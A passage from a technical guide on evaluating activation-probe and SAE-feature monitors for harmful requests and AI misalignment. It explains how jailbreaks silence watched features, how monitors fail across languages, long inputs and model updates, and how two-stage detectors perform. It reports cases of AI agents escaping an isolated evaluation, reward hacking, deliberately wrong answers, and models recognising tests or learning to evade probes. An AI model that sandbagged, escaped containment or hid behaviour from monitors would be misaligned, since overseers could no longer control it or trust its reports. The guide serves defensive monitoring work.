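| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta did better than the shift on raw activations in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, a written reminder to behave responsibly worked better than either method. Against a thirteenth attack, which adapts to the model's answers, the undefended models scored only 17 to 22, and CC-Delta raised their scores to between 25 and 36 under the same limit.

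An external text classifier that screened the prompts scored 79 to 84 on the fixed jailbreaks. That comparison leaves out any harmless prompts the classifier would have blocked, so it doesn't show which defence is better overall.

The most important finding for a monitor is that all 25 top-ranked features in Llama-3.1-8B were weaker on the request's words when a jailbreak surrounded them, and 19 never fired on those words at all. The top feature's average strength fell from 11.9 on plain requests to 2.7 inside jailbreaks, so a threshold of 5 would fall between those averages. A watch list of such features could therefore do very well in a test on plain requests and miss most of the same requests in jailbreaks.

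Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the original request activates. Their evidence comes from one model and from features they selected for having changed. Many of the features have labels unrelated to harm, such as musicians, healthy drinks and Java code, and most have nearly the same average strength on plain requests. Some may respond to something incidental, such as how early the request appears in the prompt. An engineer can check this by replacing the jailbreak text before the request with harmless text of the same length. If this also suppresses the feature, the jailbreak's content is probably not the cause.

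Even if these features do respond to harm, the model's activations may still contain other information about it when the features miss it. In the DeepMind study, a linear probe on another model detected harmful requests almost perfectly in unfamiliar jailbreaks. Running a probe on the same test prompts would show whether the signal is missing from the activations or only from the watched features.

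### Languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also studied how the features they found in Llama, Qwen and Gemma relate to a prompt's language. They covered English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi. For each language and layer, they compared the five features that best predicted a harmful answer with the five that best identified the language.

They measured the connection in two ways. The Jaccard overlap is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. Two sets of five with one feature in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. The other measure also counts features that are different but point in similar directions. For sets A and B with feature directions d_a and d_b, it is

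similarity(A, B) = average over a in A of [ max over b in B of cos(d_a, d_b) ]

In the last third of the layers, the average similarity between harm features and language features was 0.30 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen and about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma. The highest value was 0.57, for Hindi in Qwen.

These connections affected what the models wrote. When the researchers set the five Hindi harm features to zero, all three models gave fewer harmful answers, but Llama and Qwen also wrote much less of their answers in Hindi. The similarity at the edited layers was 0.52 in Llama and 0.54 in Qwen, but only 0.04 in Gemma, which kept writing in Hindi. In another experiment, replacing Vietnamese harm features with Chinese ones reduced the share of Qwen's output in Vietnamese by 61 percentage points.

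The results suggest that a monitor tuned in English may work poorly in other languages. In the last third of the layers, the overlap between English harm features and those of any other language was at most 0.033 in Llama, 0.042 in Gemma and 0.125 in Qwen. By comparison, the overlap between Arabic and Russian in Qwen was 0.515. An engineer who chose the five best features in English would therefore miss nearly all of the best ones for Hindi or Arabic.

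The English features might still fire on harmful prompts in other languages, but the study didn't measure this. They predict a harmful answer, whereas a feature for a subject such as weapons might be less tied to one language. In tests of complete classifiers, the bioweapons classifier did well on translated prompts, but the English-trained toxicity classifiers of Gallifant and colleagues did worse in other languages.

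False alarm rates could also differ between languages. Suppose a harm feature uses the same vector for its encoder and decoder, and that vector has a cosine similarity of 0.57 with the direction for Hindi. A harmless Hindi text with strength 10 along the Hindi direction then adds 5.7 to the harm feature's strength, which is enough to exceed an alarm threshold of 5. A real SAE's encoder can partly correct for this interference, but an engineer still needs both harmless and harmful test prompts in every language. A detection rate measured only on harmful prompts could make this monitor look excellent even though it flags harmless Hindi text.

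Translated prompts allow a direct comparison between languages because the content stays the same. But they are a poor substitute for prompts written by native speakers, which may include slang, mixed languages and subjects that English speakers didn't think of.

### Harm spread over messages

A conversation can be harmful as a whole even if every message looks harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes such cases from direct harm, in which a single message is enough to achieve a harmful aim. A detector that reads each message separately can reliably catch only direct harm.

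A monitor that reads activations has some advantage within one conversation, because the activations for the last message can reflect earlier messages. But if a user splits a task across separate conversations, no activation reflects the whole task. *Stateful* monitoring keeps information from many conversations to look for patterns across them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) applies it to tasks that AI agents split between user accounts. In a two-month exercise in which people tried to defeat the system, stateful monitoring also helped against jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of them across accounts.

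The way a detector combines message scores also affects which conversations it flags. Suppose three messages each score 1 and the alarm threshold is 2.5. A detector that uses the highest score raises no alarm, while one that adds the scores gets 3 and does. However, 30 harmless messages that score 0.1 each also add up to 3, so a simple sum can flag a long conversation even when it is harmless.

Max-pooling has a similar problem, because a longer text has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a prompt of 100 tokens and 63% for one of 10,000. Real tokens are not independent, so the increase would probably be smaller, but a threshold chosen on short prompts can still be far too low for long ones. Averaging over the whole text can instead hide one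 harmful paragraph in a long document.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that probes for detecting cyber misuse failed on long inputs when their training data contained only short ones. Training on long inputs was possible but raised training costs more than tenfold. Problems with multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks were only partly solved. Engineers should therefore test input length and number of turns separately, because long documents and long conversations can cause different errors.

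The timing of an alarm also matters, because a monitor can get credit for flagging a harmless first message if any alarm in a harmful conversation counts as a success. The misuse benchmark avoids this by counting an alarm only if it falls within a set window. A test on single prompts cannot show whether a monitor would raise an alarm in time.

### Model updates

Developers often fine-tune a model after someone has trained a dictionary for it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, tested whether the dictionary still works afterwards. They took dictionaries trained on base models, which have learned only to continue text, and applied them to chat models, which have been trained further to answer users. They replaced each chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction of them. In Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B,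 the chat model predicted text almost as well as with a dictionary trained on its own activations. In the first version of Gemma 2B, the transfer failed.

Predictions can stay good despite changes that matter to a monitor. In Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary explained 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own dictionary. It also used more features per token, an average of 126 instead of 101. The researchers left out less than 1% of tokens, whose extremely large activations the dictionaries could not reconstruct across models. A deployed monitor would have to exclude those tokens too.

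In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned the small chat model Gemma 3 1B on separate tasks and compared individual activations before and after, using the same dictionary for both. The table gives the average cosine similarity at layer 22 of 26, after training on 2,000 examples of each task.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
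| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The raw activations have a cosine similarity of 0.96, but two vectors of equal length with that similarity still differ by 28% of their length. A large component that stays the same can also keep the cosine high while a smaller one changes. For example, the vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, yet a feature that measures only positive values of the second coordinate goes from 1 to 0. The features in Chopra's experiment changed less in earlier layers, with similarities of 0.83 to 0.91 for the same tasks.

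Chopra didn't test a detector, and a watched feature may have changed much more or less than the average. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly changed a small subset of features. An engineer should therefore compare each watched feature's strength on the same texts before and after a model update.

Compressing a model can also stop features from activating. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied an existing dictionary to versions of Gemma 3 1B with half of the weights set to zero. The dictionary explained 98.9% of the variance in the original model and 97.6% after pruning with Wanda, a method that considers the inputs to each weight as well as its size. When the smallest weights were removed instead, the dictionary still explained about 92%, but the average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. A watch list may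 therefore fail after an update even if the dictionary still explains most of the variance.

Linear probes can also work less well after the model they monitor is fine-tuned. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) kept probes fixed while fine-tuning models to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probes' AUC fell by about 0.08 to 0.10. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, caused no comparable drop. The paper notes that Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, also found that safety fine-tuning affected probes much more than quantization did. Describing each activation by its similarity to a set of local reference examples reduced the drop in AUC after fine-tuning in the 3B model but increased it in the 7B model.

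An update can make the old threshold wrong without changing the AUC. Suppose two harmful prompts score 3 and 4, two harmless ones score 0 and 1, and the threshold is 2. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, the AUC remains 1.0, but one harmless prompt now raises an alarm. If it lowers every score by 1.5, the monitor misses one harmful prompt. The engineer has to measure detection and false-positive rates at the old threshold before choosing a new one.

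An engineer moving the monitor to a new model may not need to train a new SAE from scratch. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned a map of the form x′ = Ax + b from one model's activations to another's, and used it to transfer the SAE's weights. Starting from the transferred weights reduced the compute needed to train an SAE on a larger model by up to 50%. Different kinds of features transferred differently, so the engineer would still have to check each feature on the watch list.

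Another option is to read the text with a separate model that never changes, as Goodfire's detector of personal data does. Gallifant and colleagues found that features from Gemma 2 2B were nearly as good as the 9B chat model's own features at predicting whether the 9B model would answer correctly. Using a separate model avoids replacing the dictionary every time the main model is updated, but running it takes more compute. A smaller model may also fail to understand an encoded or unusual request that the main model can answer.

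An adversary can also defeat activation monitors by optimising against them, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows for a fixed linear probe.

### A test plan

A monitor can pass an overall test and still fail on one language or one kind of request. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUC above 0.91 on varied real-world data for probes trained on synthetic examples. That is encouraging for operators with few real examples, but they also need the result for each dataset. The following plan keeps every test set out of training and the choice of thresholds.

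| Held-out set | Results to report separately | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Real harmless traffic, including news, fiction and safety advice | language, subject and length | more false alarms than reviewers can handle, or a much higher rate for one language |
| Human-written harmful requests, each with a similar harmless one | every dangerous concept | detection below the agreed minimum for any concept the monitor is supposed to cover |
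| The same requests in several grammatical forms | each form | a form below the minimum, even if the average passes |
| Harmful requests in types of jailbreak absent from training | each type, compared with the plain request | watched features fall silent and no other detector catches the requests |
| Requests by native speakers, with translations for comparison | each supported language | too many misses or false alarms in any language |
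| Long documents and conversations with several turns | length, number of turns and time of the alarm | alarms that usually come too late, or false alarms that rise sharply with length |
| All of these sets on the updated model | each watched feature and each detector at its old threshold | a silent feature, or any result that no longer meets its limit |

The operator should set the limits before seeing the results. Each subject needs its own limit, because a detection rate of 80% might be acceptable for scam emails but far too low for biological weapons. If the dictionary has no feature for a concept, the operator should note in the plan that the watch list doesn't cover it.

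Small test sets can make a monitor look better than it is. If it catches 45 of 50 harmful requests in Hindi, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it catches 180 of 200, the interval narrows to about 85% to 93%. If the minimum acceptable rate is 80%, only the larger test shows with reasonable confidence that the monitor meets it. Even if the monitor catches 100 of 100, its true miss rate could be about 3%.

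These calculations treat the requests as independent, but twenty paraphrases of one scam email provide much less information than twenty different scams. An engineer should therefore count all versions of a request as one group when calculating the interval. The engineer should also keep them together in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the test might include translations of requests used in training, which could inflate the monitor's score.

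## Deciding what a feature-based monitor should do in a deployed system

Once an engineer has measured how often a monitor misses harmful requests and how often it flags harmless ones, the operator still has to decide how to use it. The system could stop the model's answer after an alarm or send the conversation to a reviewer. The operator might also use features only to explain another detector's alarms, or treat a lack of alarms as evidence that a model is safe. A monitor can be good enough for one of these uses but not for another.

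### Which detectors companies use

Few companies have described a working product that monitors features. The clearest case is the detector of personally identifiable information (PII) for Rakuten, which Goodfire lists among its publications as "SAE Probes for PII Detection". Other developers mostly describe probes. Anthropic, for example, uses them to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user, according to Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*.

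OpenAI uses probes to monitor its most capable models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, such as deception or unauthorised access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four successive layers: activation probes, a model that reviews the conversation, an agent that investigates suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation before a person responds.

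OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. It also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the next layer because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). Some of the most sensitive activity, including the largest reinforcement-learning runs, skips the probes and goes to the reviewing model.

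A random sample lets an operator estimate what the probes miss. If reviewers find three serious cases in the 5% sample, there are probably about 60 among all the unflagged activity. The sample is much less useful for rare problems. If the probes miss six cases, the sample has only a 26% chance of containing any of them (1 − 0.95⁶). Even if they miss 50, it has about an 8% chance of containing none. These figures assume that the next layer recognises every case it receives.

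OpenAI expanded this system after July 2026, when its agents escaped an isolated cybersecurity evaluation and ran code on servers belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for that evaluation. OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this reconstruction itself, and no independent check has been published. The replay also tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the probes contributed.

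In reward hacking, an AI agent cheats to get a high score instead of doing the task as intended. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and the probes Goodfire built to detect it in real time. Press coverage links this work to a monitor that Goodfire offered in October 2026 on Baseten, a platform for running AI models. One press summary gives the monitor's detection rate as 94% with 8.7% false positives, and another gives 93% with 5.5%. The figures may come from different models, tests or thresholds.

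This monitor probably reads raw activations rather than features. In its September 2026 guidance, Goodfire advised against using an SAE when the concept is known in advance, as it is for reward hacking. The word "probe" does not settle the question, because Goodfire also used it for the Rakuten detector.

### Cheap monitors for bioweapons prompts

Checking every prompt with a second language model is expensive. When Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the cost of running the system rose by about 25%. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper method by comparing detectors that reuse computations the main model already performs but don't use features.

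The researchers trained the detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about building biological weapons. The main model was the largest in a family based on Claude 3 Sonnet. All the detectors used only the prompt as input, so they could not detect whether the model went on to help.

Three of the detectors were linear probes. The first averaged the activations over all the tokens before scoring them. The second scored each token separately and kept a moving average,

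EMA_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 EMA_{t−1}

where s_t is the score of token t and the average starts at zero. The prompt's final score is the highest value that the moving average reaches. Suppose that three consecutive tokens in a prompt of 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0. The moving average rises to 0.45, 0.68 and then 0.79, while a plain average of the scores would be 0.0027. A single token at 0.9 reaches only 0.45, so one stray activation is less likely to cause an alarm.

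For the third probe, the researchers added a question to the prompt asking whether it contained harmful biological information, then read the activation at the last token. They also retrained the main model's final layer to answer this question. For comparison, they trained smaller models from the same family as separate classifiers. The compute figures in the table are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the models' architecture confidential.

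| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | worse than the smallest separate model, which costs 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe on an added question | 3% | about the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | about the same as a separate model costing 25% |

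The performance ranking uses a variant of the AUC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. Rates below 1% therefore account for half of the score, but only a hundredth of the range of an ordinary AUC. This suits an operator who can tolerate few false alarms, but the score is not a detection rate. The harmful test cases were about 2,500 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier defence, and about 4,000 dangerous questions in altered forms, such as jailbreaks and other languages. The score combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how many of the human attacks each detector caught.

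Results on familiar prompts did not reliably predict results on the new prompts used in the test. The retrained layer and much smaller separate models had about the same loss on data like the training set, but the retrained layer did far better on the new prompts. An engineer who chose a detector by its loss on familiar prompts could have rejected one of the best.

The attackers had targeted Claude 3.5 models and knew nothing about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse against someone who attacks them directly, partly because they are built into the model under attack.

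The researchers also tested two-stage systems, in which a cheap detector passes suspicious prompts to the most expensive classifier and treats the rest as harmless. If f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, then

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

For example, suppose the second stage uses as much compute as the main model, and f is 5%. With the moving-average probe as the first stage, the total is 0.1% + 5%, or 5.1% of the main model's compute. With the retrained layer, it is 9.25%. With either first stage, the researchers could reduce the full classifier's compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The probe was the better choice for compute budgets under 5%, because the retrained layer alone uses most of such a budget.

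Anthropic later used a probe as the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++. Researchers developing probes for Google's Gemini tried a similar arrangement, in which they consulted a language model only when the probe was uncertain. The combination had a lower test loss than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, concludes from the two projects that combining probes with classifiers can reduce costs and errors.

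A watch list could also serve as a first stage, but the second stage would never receive a conversation that the first stage passes as harmless. If the dictionary has no feature for a subject, a better second stage cannot make up for the gap. Compute would be a lesser concern. In an SAE that applies a separate threshold to each feature, a list of ten features requires only ten rows of the encoder matrix, so it takes about as much compute as ten probes. A TopK SAE takes more because it has to compute every feature's score to determine which ones to keep.

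### When harmful conversations are rare

Suppose a monitor for dangerous content has a detection rate of 94% and a false-positive rate of 8.7%, the first pair of figures from the coverage of Goodfire's product. If 100 of a million sessions are harmful, it catches 94 of them and wrongly flags about 87,000 others, so only about one alarm in 930 is correct. With a detection rate of 93% and a false-positive rate of 5.5%, it catches 93 and wrongly flags about 55,000, so about one alarm in 590 is correct. Either monitor would be unsuitable for blocking sessions automatically. Reviewing the first monitor's alarms at two minutes each would take a person about 2,900 hours.

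The same monitor could be much more useful for reward hacking, which is sometimes very common. Booth reports that in one of Goodfire's experiments, models had access to a file with the answers to maths puzzles, and ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time. If 10% of a million sessions involved reward hacking, the monitor would correctly flag 94,000 sessions and wrongly flag 78,300, so more than half of its alarms would be correct.

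For rare harms, the operator can run a second check that uses more resources on only the flagged sessions. Suppose it flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The operator could then run a third check with the same rates on the sessions that are still flagged.

| Stage | Sessions read | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
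|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 1,000,000 | 94 | 86,991 | 0.1% |
| Second check | 87,085 | 85 | 870 | 9% |
| Third check | 955 | 76 | 9 | 90% |

The second check reduces the reviewers' work by about 99% but filters out nine of the harmful sessions that the first monitor caught. After the third check, the system misses 24 harmful sessions instead of six. An operator might therefore stop after two automatic stages and have people read the 955 remaining sessions, which would take about 32 hours.

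Running the second check on every session would catch 90 harmful ones, five more than the two-stage system. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless sessions, and the operator would pay for a million expensive checks instead of 87,000.

### Whether two detectors make the same mistakes

This calculation depends heavily on the detectors' errors being independent, and they might not be. If words about poison or explosives trigger both detectors, the second will tend to confirm the first one's false alarms.

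Suppose the second check still has the same rates over all traffic, but wrongly confirms 10% of the harmless sessions that the first monitor flagged. Suppose it also misses all six harmful sessions that the first monitor missed, along with four others. The table compares this case with independent errors. It also includes a rule under which an alarm from either detector is enough.

| Rule | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
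|---|---|---|
| Both detectors must flag the session | 85 caught, 870 false alarms | 90 caught, 8,700 false alarms |
| Either detector is enough | 99 caught, 96,000 false alarms | 94 caught, 88,000 false alarms |

When both detectors must agree to raise an alarm, shared errors multiply the false alarms by ten, although slightly fewer harmful sessions escape. When either detector can raise an alarm alone, shared errors mean that the second no longer catches anything the first missed. An operator who adds a detector to reduce false alarms should therefore look for one that makes different false alarms. To catch more harm, the operator needs one that misses different harmful sessions, and has to run both detectors on all the traffic.

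Some evidence suggests that the two stages of a monitor can make different errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their two-stage systems sometimes did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, even though the first stage was weaker. They think the first stage removed many conversations that the second would have wrongly flagged and few that it would have correctly flagged. But an attacker who finds prompts that reliably pass the first stage never faces the second, so this advantage on a fixed test may disappear in deployment.

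A classifier that reads features can make the same errors as one that reads raw activations. In the bioweapons experiment, both kinds learned the shortcut about academic formatting because they had the same training data. A watch list has no labelled training prompts to learn such a shortcut from, so combining one with a probe may work better than combining two classifiers. The watch list and the probe would still both fail if the model did not represent an encoded or unusual request as harmful. The comparisons between features and probes mostly scored each method separately, so it is unclear how often both miss the same cases.

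An engineer can use existing test cases to measure how often two detectors miss the same harmful requests. Suppose one detector misses 20 of 200 harmful requests and another misses 30. If their misses were independent, both would miss about three of the same requests. If they miss 15 of the same requests, adding the second detector reduces misses only from 20 to 15. The engineer should repeat the count for false alarms on harmless requests, and for each language and type of jailbreak, because two detectors that rarely make the same errors overall may still do so often on one kind of request.

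A detector that reads something other than activations is more likely to make different mistakes. OpenAI's reviewing model reads an agent's conversation, including its written reasoning. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning but submitted only five, two of which it had deliberately made wrong. A reviewer could catch that by comparing the reasoning with the answer. If the model had kept the plan out of its written reasoning, that comparison would not reveal it, but activations still might.

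For sensitive work, OpenAI's last automated layer also compares the transcript with network records, according to Diario TI. These records can show that an agent contacted an outside server, regardless of what the model wrote or how it represented the action internally. Dangerous text creates no such record, so an operator who monitors chat has fewer independent sources of evidence. Stateful monitors use one such source, the pattern of requests across accounts.

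### Auditing a model before release

In an audit, researchers closely examine a limited number of conversations, usually before a developer releases a model. An auditor can spend an hour on one transcript and test a suspicious feature by steering it, so a misleading feature does less harm than it would in a monitor that runs on a million sessions. Auditors can also look for problems that nobody has described in advance. They can run the same prompts through a model before and after training, list the features that changed most, and investigate what those features do. If training on business emails strengthened a feature for scams, for example, they could write new prompts to test whether the model had become more likely to help with fraud.

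Developers have begun giving outside specialists the access this requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse OpenAI's models during training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish its findings.

An audit with features is still limited to the concepts in the dictionary. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid a fixed dictionary by describing an activation in ordinary English. According to The Decoder, one part of an NLA turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two parts together by reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

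Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one scenario, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It refused to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, without mentioning that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, the NLA descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning.

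A model that refuses a dangerous request in an audit because it recognises the test may still answer the same request from a real user. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found related evidence in an earlier study of covert rule-breaking. The model they studied took more covert actions when they removed signs of test awareness from its reasoning, and fewer when they added them. An auditor who finds signs of test awareness should therefore treat a low rate of harmful answers as weaker evidence of safety.

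An NLA's training allows several kinds of error. Like an SAE, an NLA can omit something important that contributes little to the vector. If an activation represents business emails strongly and deception weakly, a description that mentions only the emails can still be enough to reconstruct the activation closely. An auditor reading that description would find no sign of deception.

The description can also include false details. The reward depends on the rebuilt vector, so a made-up detail doesn't lower the reward if the second part ignores it. Because the two parts train together, they could also come to use a phrase to mean something other than its ordinary meaning. An auditor may also trust a fluent sentence more than a list of features with strengths, whether or not the sentence is more accurate.

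An auditor can check a description by deleting a claim from it and rebuilding the activation. If the vector barely changes, the claim contributed little to the reconstruction. If it does change, the auditor can put the new vector into the model and see whether the model's answer changes too. This takes time, and writing a description requires far more computation than a probe's single dot product. NLAs are therefore better suited to a few important transcripts than to screening all traffic.

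### The evidence for each use

Each use of a monitor requires a different kind of evidence. A good result for one does not count for much in another.

| Use | What the operator needs to know | Most serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking an answer | the false-positive rate on real traffic, and the detection rate against people trying to avoid the monitor | turning away harmless users |
| Sending a case for review | the detection rate for each subject, and how many alarms reviewers can handle | harmful cases that never reach a reviewer |
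| Explaining an alarm | whether the labels are accurate, and whether those features contributed to the alarm | a convincing explanation that is wrong |
| Supporting a safety claim | how much harm the monitor could miss, including subjects without a feature | treating silence as proof of safety |

Blocking requires the largest tests on harmless conversations. If an operator is willing to block at most one harmless session in 10,000, showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below this limit takes about 30,000 independent harmless sessions, even if the monitor raises no false alarms. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless prompts is far too small. The monitor also has to detect harmful content before the user reads it. Probes have an advantage here because they can score an answer as the model generates it, while a separate classifier adds at least a short delay.

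Review tolerates many more false alarms, so it is a more reasonable use for a watch list, particularly when there are no labelled examples for training a probe. The operator can set the threshold to match the reviewers' capacity and reserve some of that capacity for a random sample of unflagged conversations. If reviewers can read 1,000 conversations a day, they might read 800 flagged conversations and 200 from the random sample. Without that sample, the operator would not learn what the monitor misses.

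When another detector raises the alarms and the features only explain them, a low detection rate for the features matters less than whether the explanations help reviewers make better decisions. An operator can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same mixture of true and false alarms and showing the feature labels to only one group. If the group with labels is faster but upholds more false alarms, the labels are making weak cases look convincing. An operator who compares only how often the groups confirm real harm would miss this problem.

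Supporting a safety claim is the most demanding use of a monitor, because the claim relies on the absence of alarms, which is no evidence about subjects the monitor has no feature for. A developer can still use tests to support a narrow claim, such as that a monitor catches at least 80% of scam requests in six named languages. To claim that a model contains no dangerous knowledge, the developer would need a complete dictionary of the model's features, which nobody has.

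A monitor's alarms can also become less informative if developers train the model to avoid them. Booth describes a method from Goodfire that uses probes during training to reward models for solving a task in the right way. Goodfire has tested it only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the most capable ones. If a developer adopts this method, fewer alarms from the same probe could mean that the model behaves better, or that it has learned to represent bad behaviour in a way the probe does not detect. A detector not used in training would help distinguish these cases.

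Other safeguards can limit the damage when a monitor fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes monitoring as one measure alongside alignment training, isolated environments and safeguards that block actions. An isolated environment can stop an agent from reaching the internet even if no detector recognises what the agent is doing. Isolation cannot stop a chat model from giving a user dangerous advice, so a claim about misuse depends more on the model's refusals and the monitor's detection rate.

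Outside evaluators can check whether a developer's evidence supports its claims. ITPro describes agreements under which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. To assess a feature-based monitor, an evaluator would need the list of watched features, their thresholds, and the subjects for which the developer looked for a feature and found none. It would also need to write its own harmful and harmless test conversations, because a monitor is likely to do well on prompts similar to those used to choose its features.
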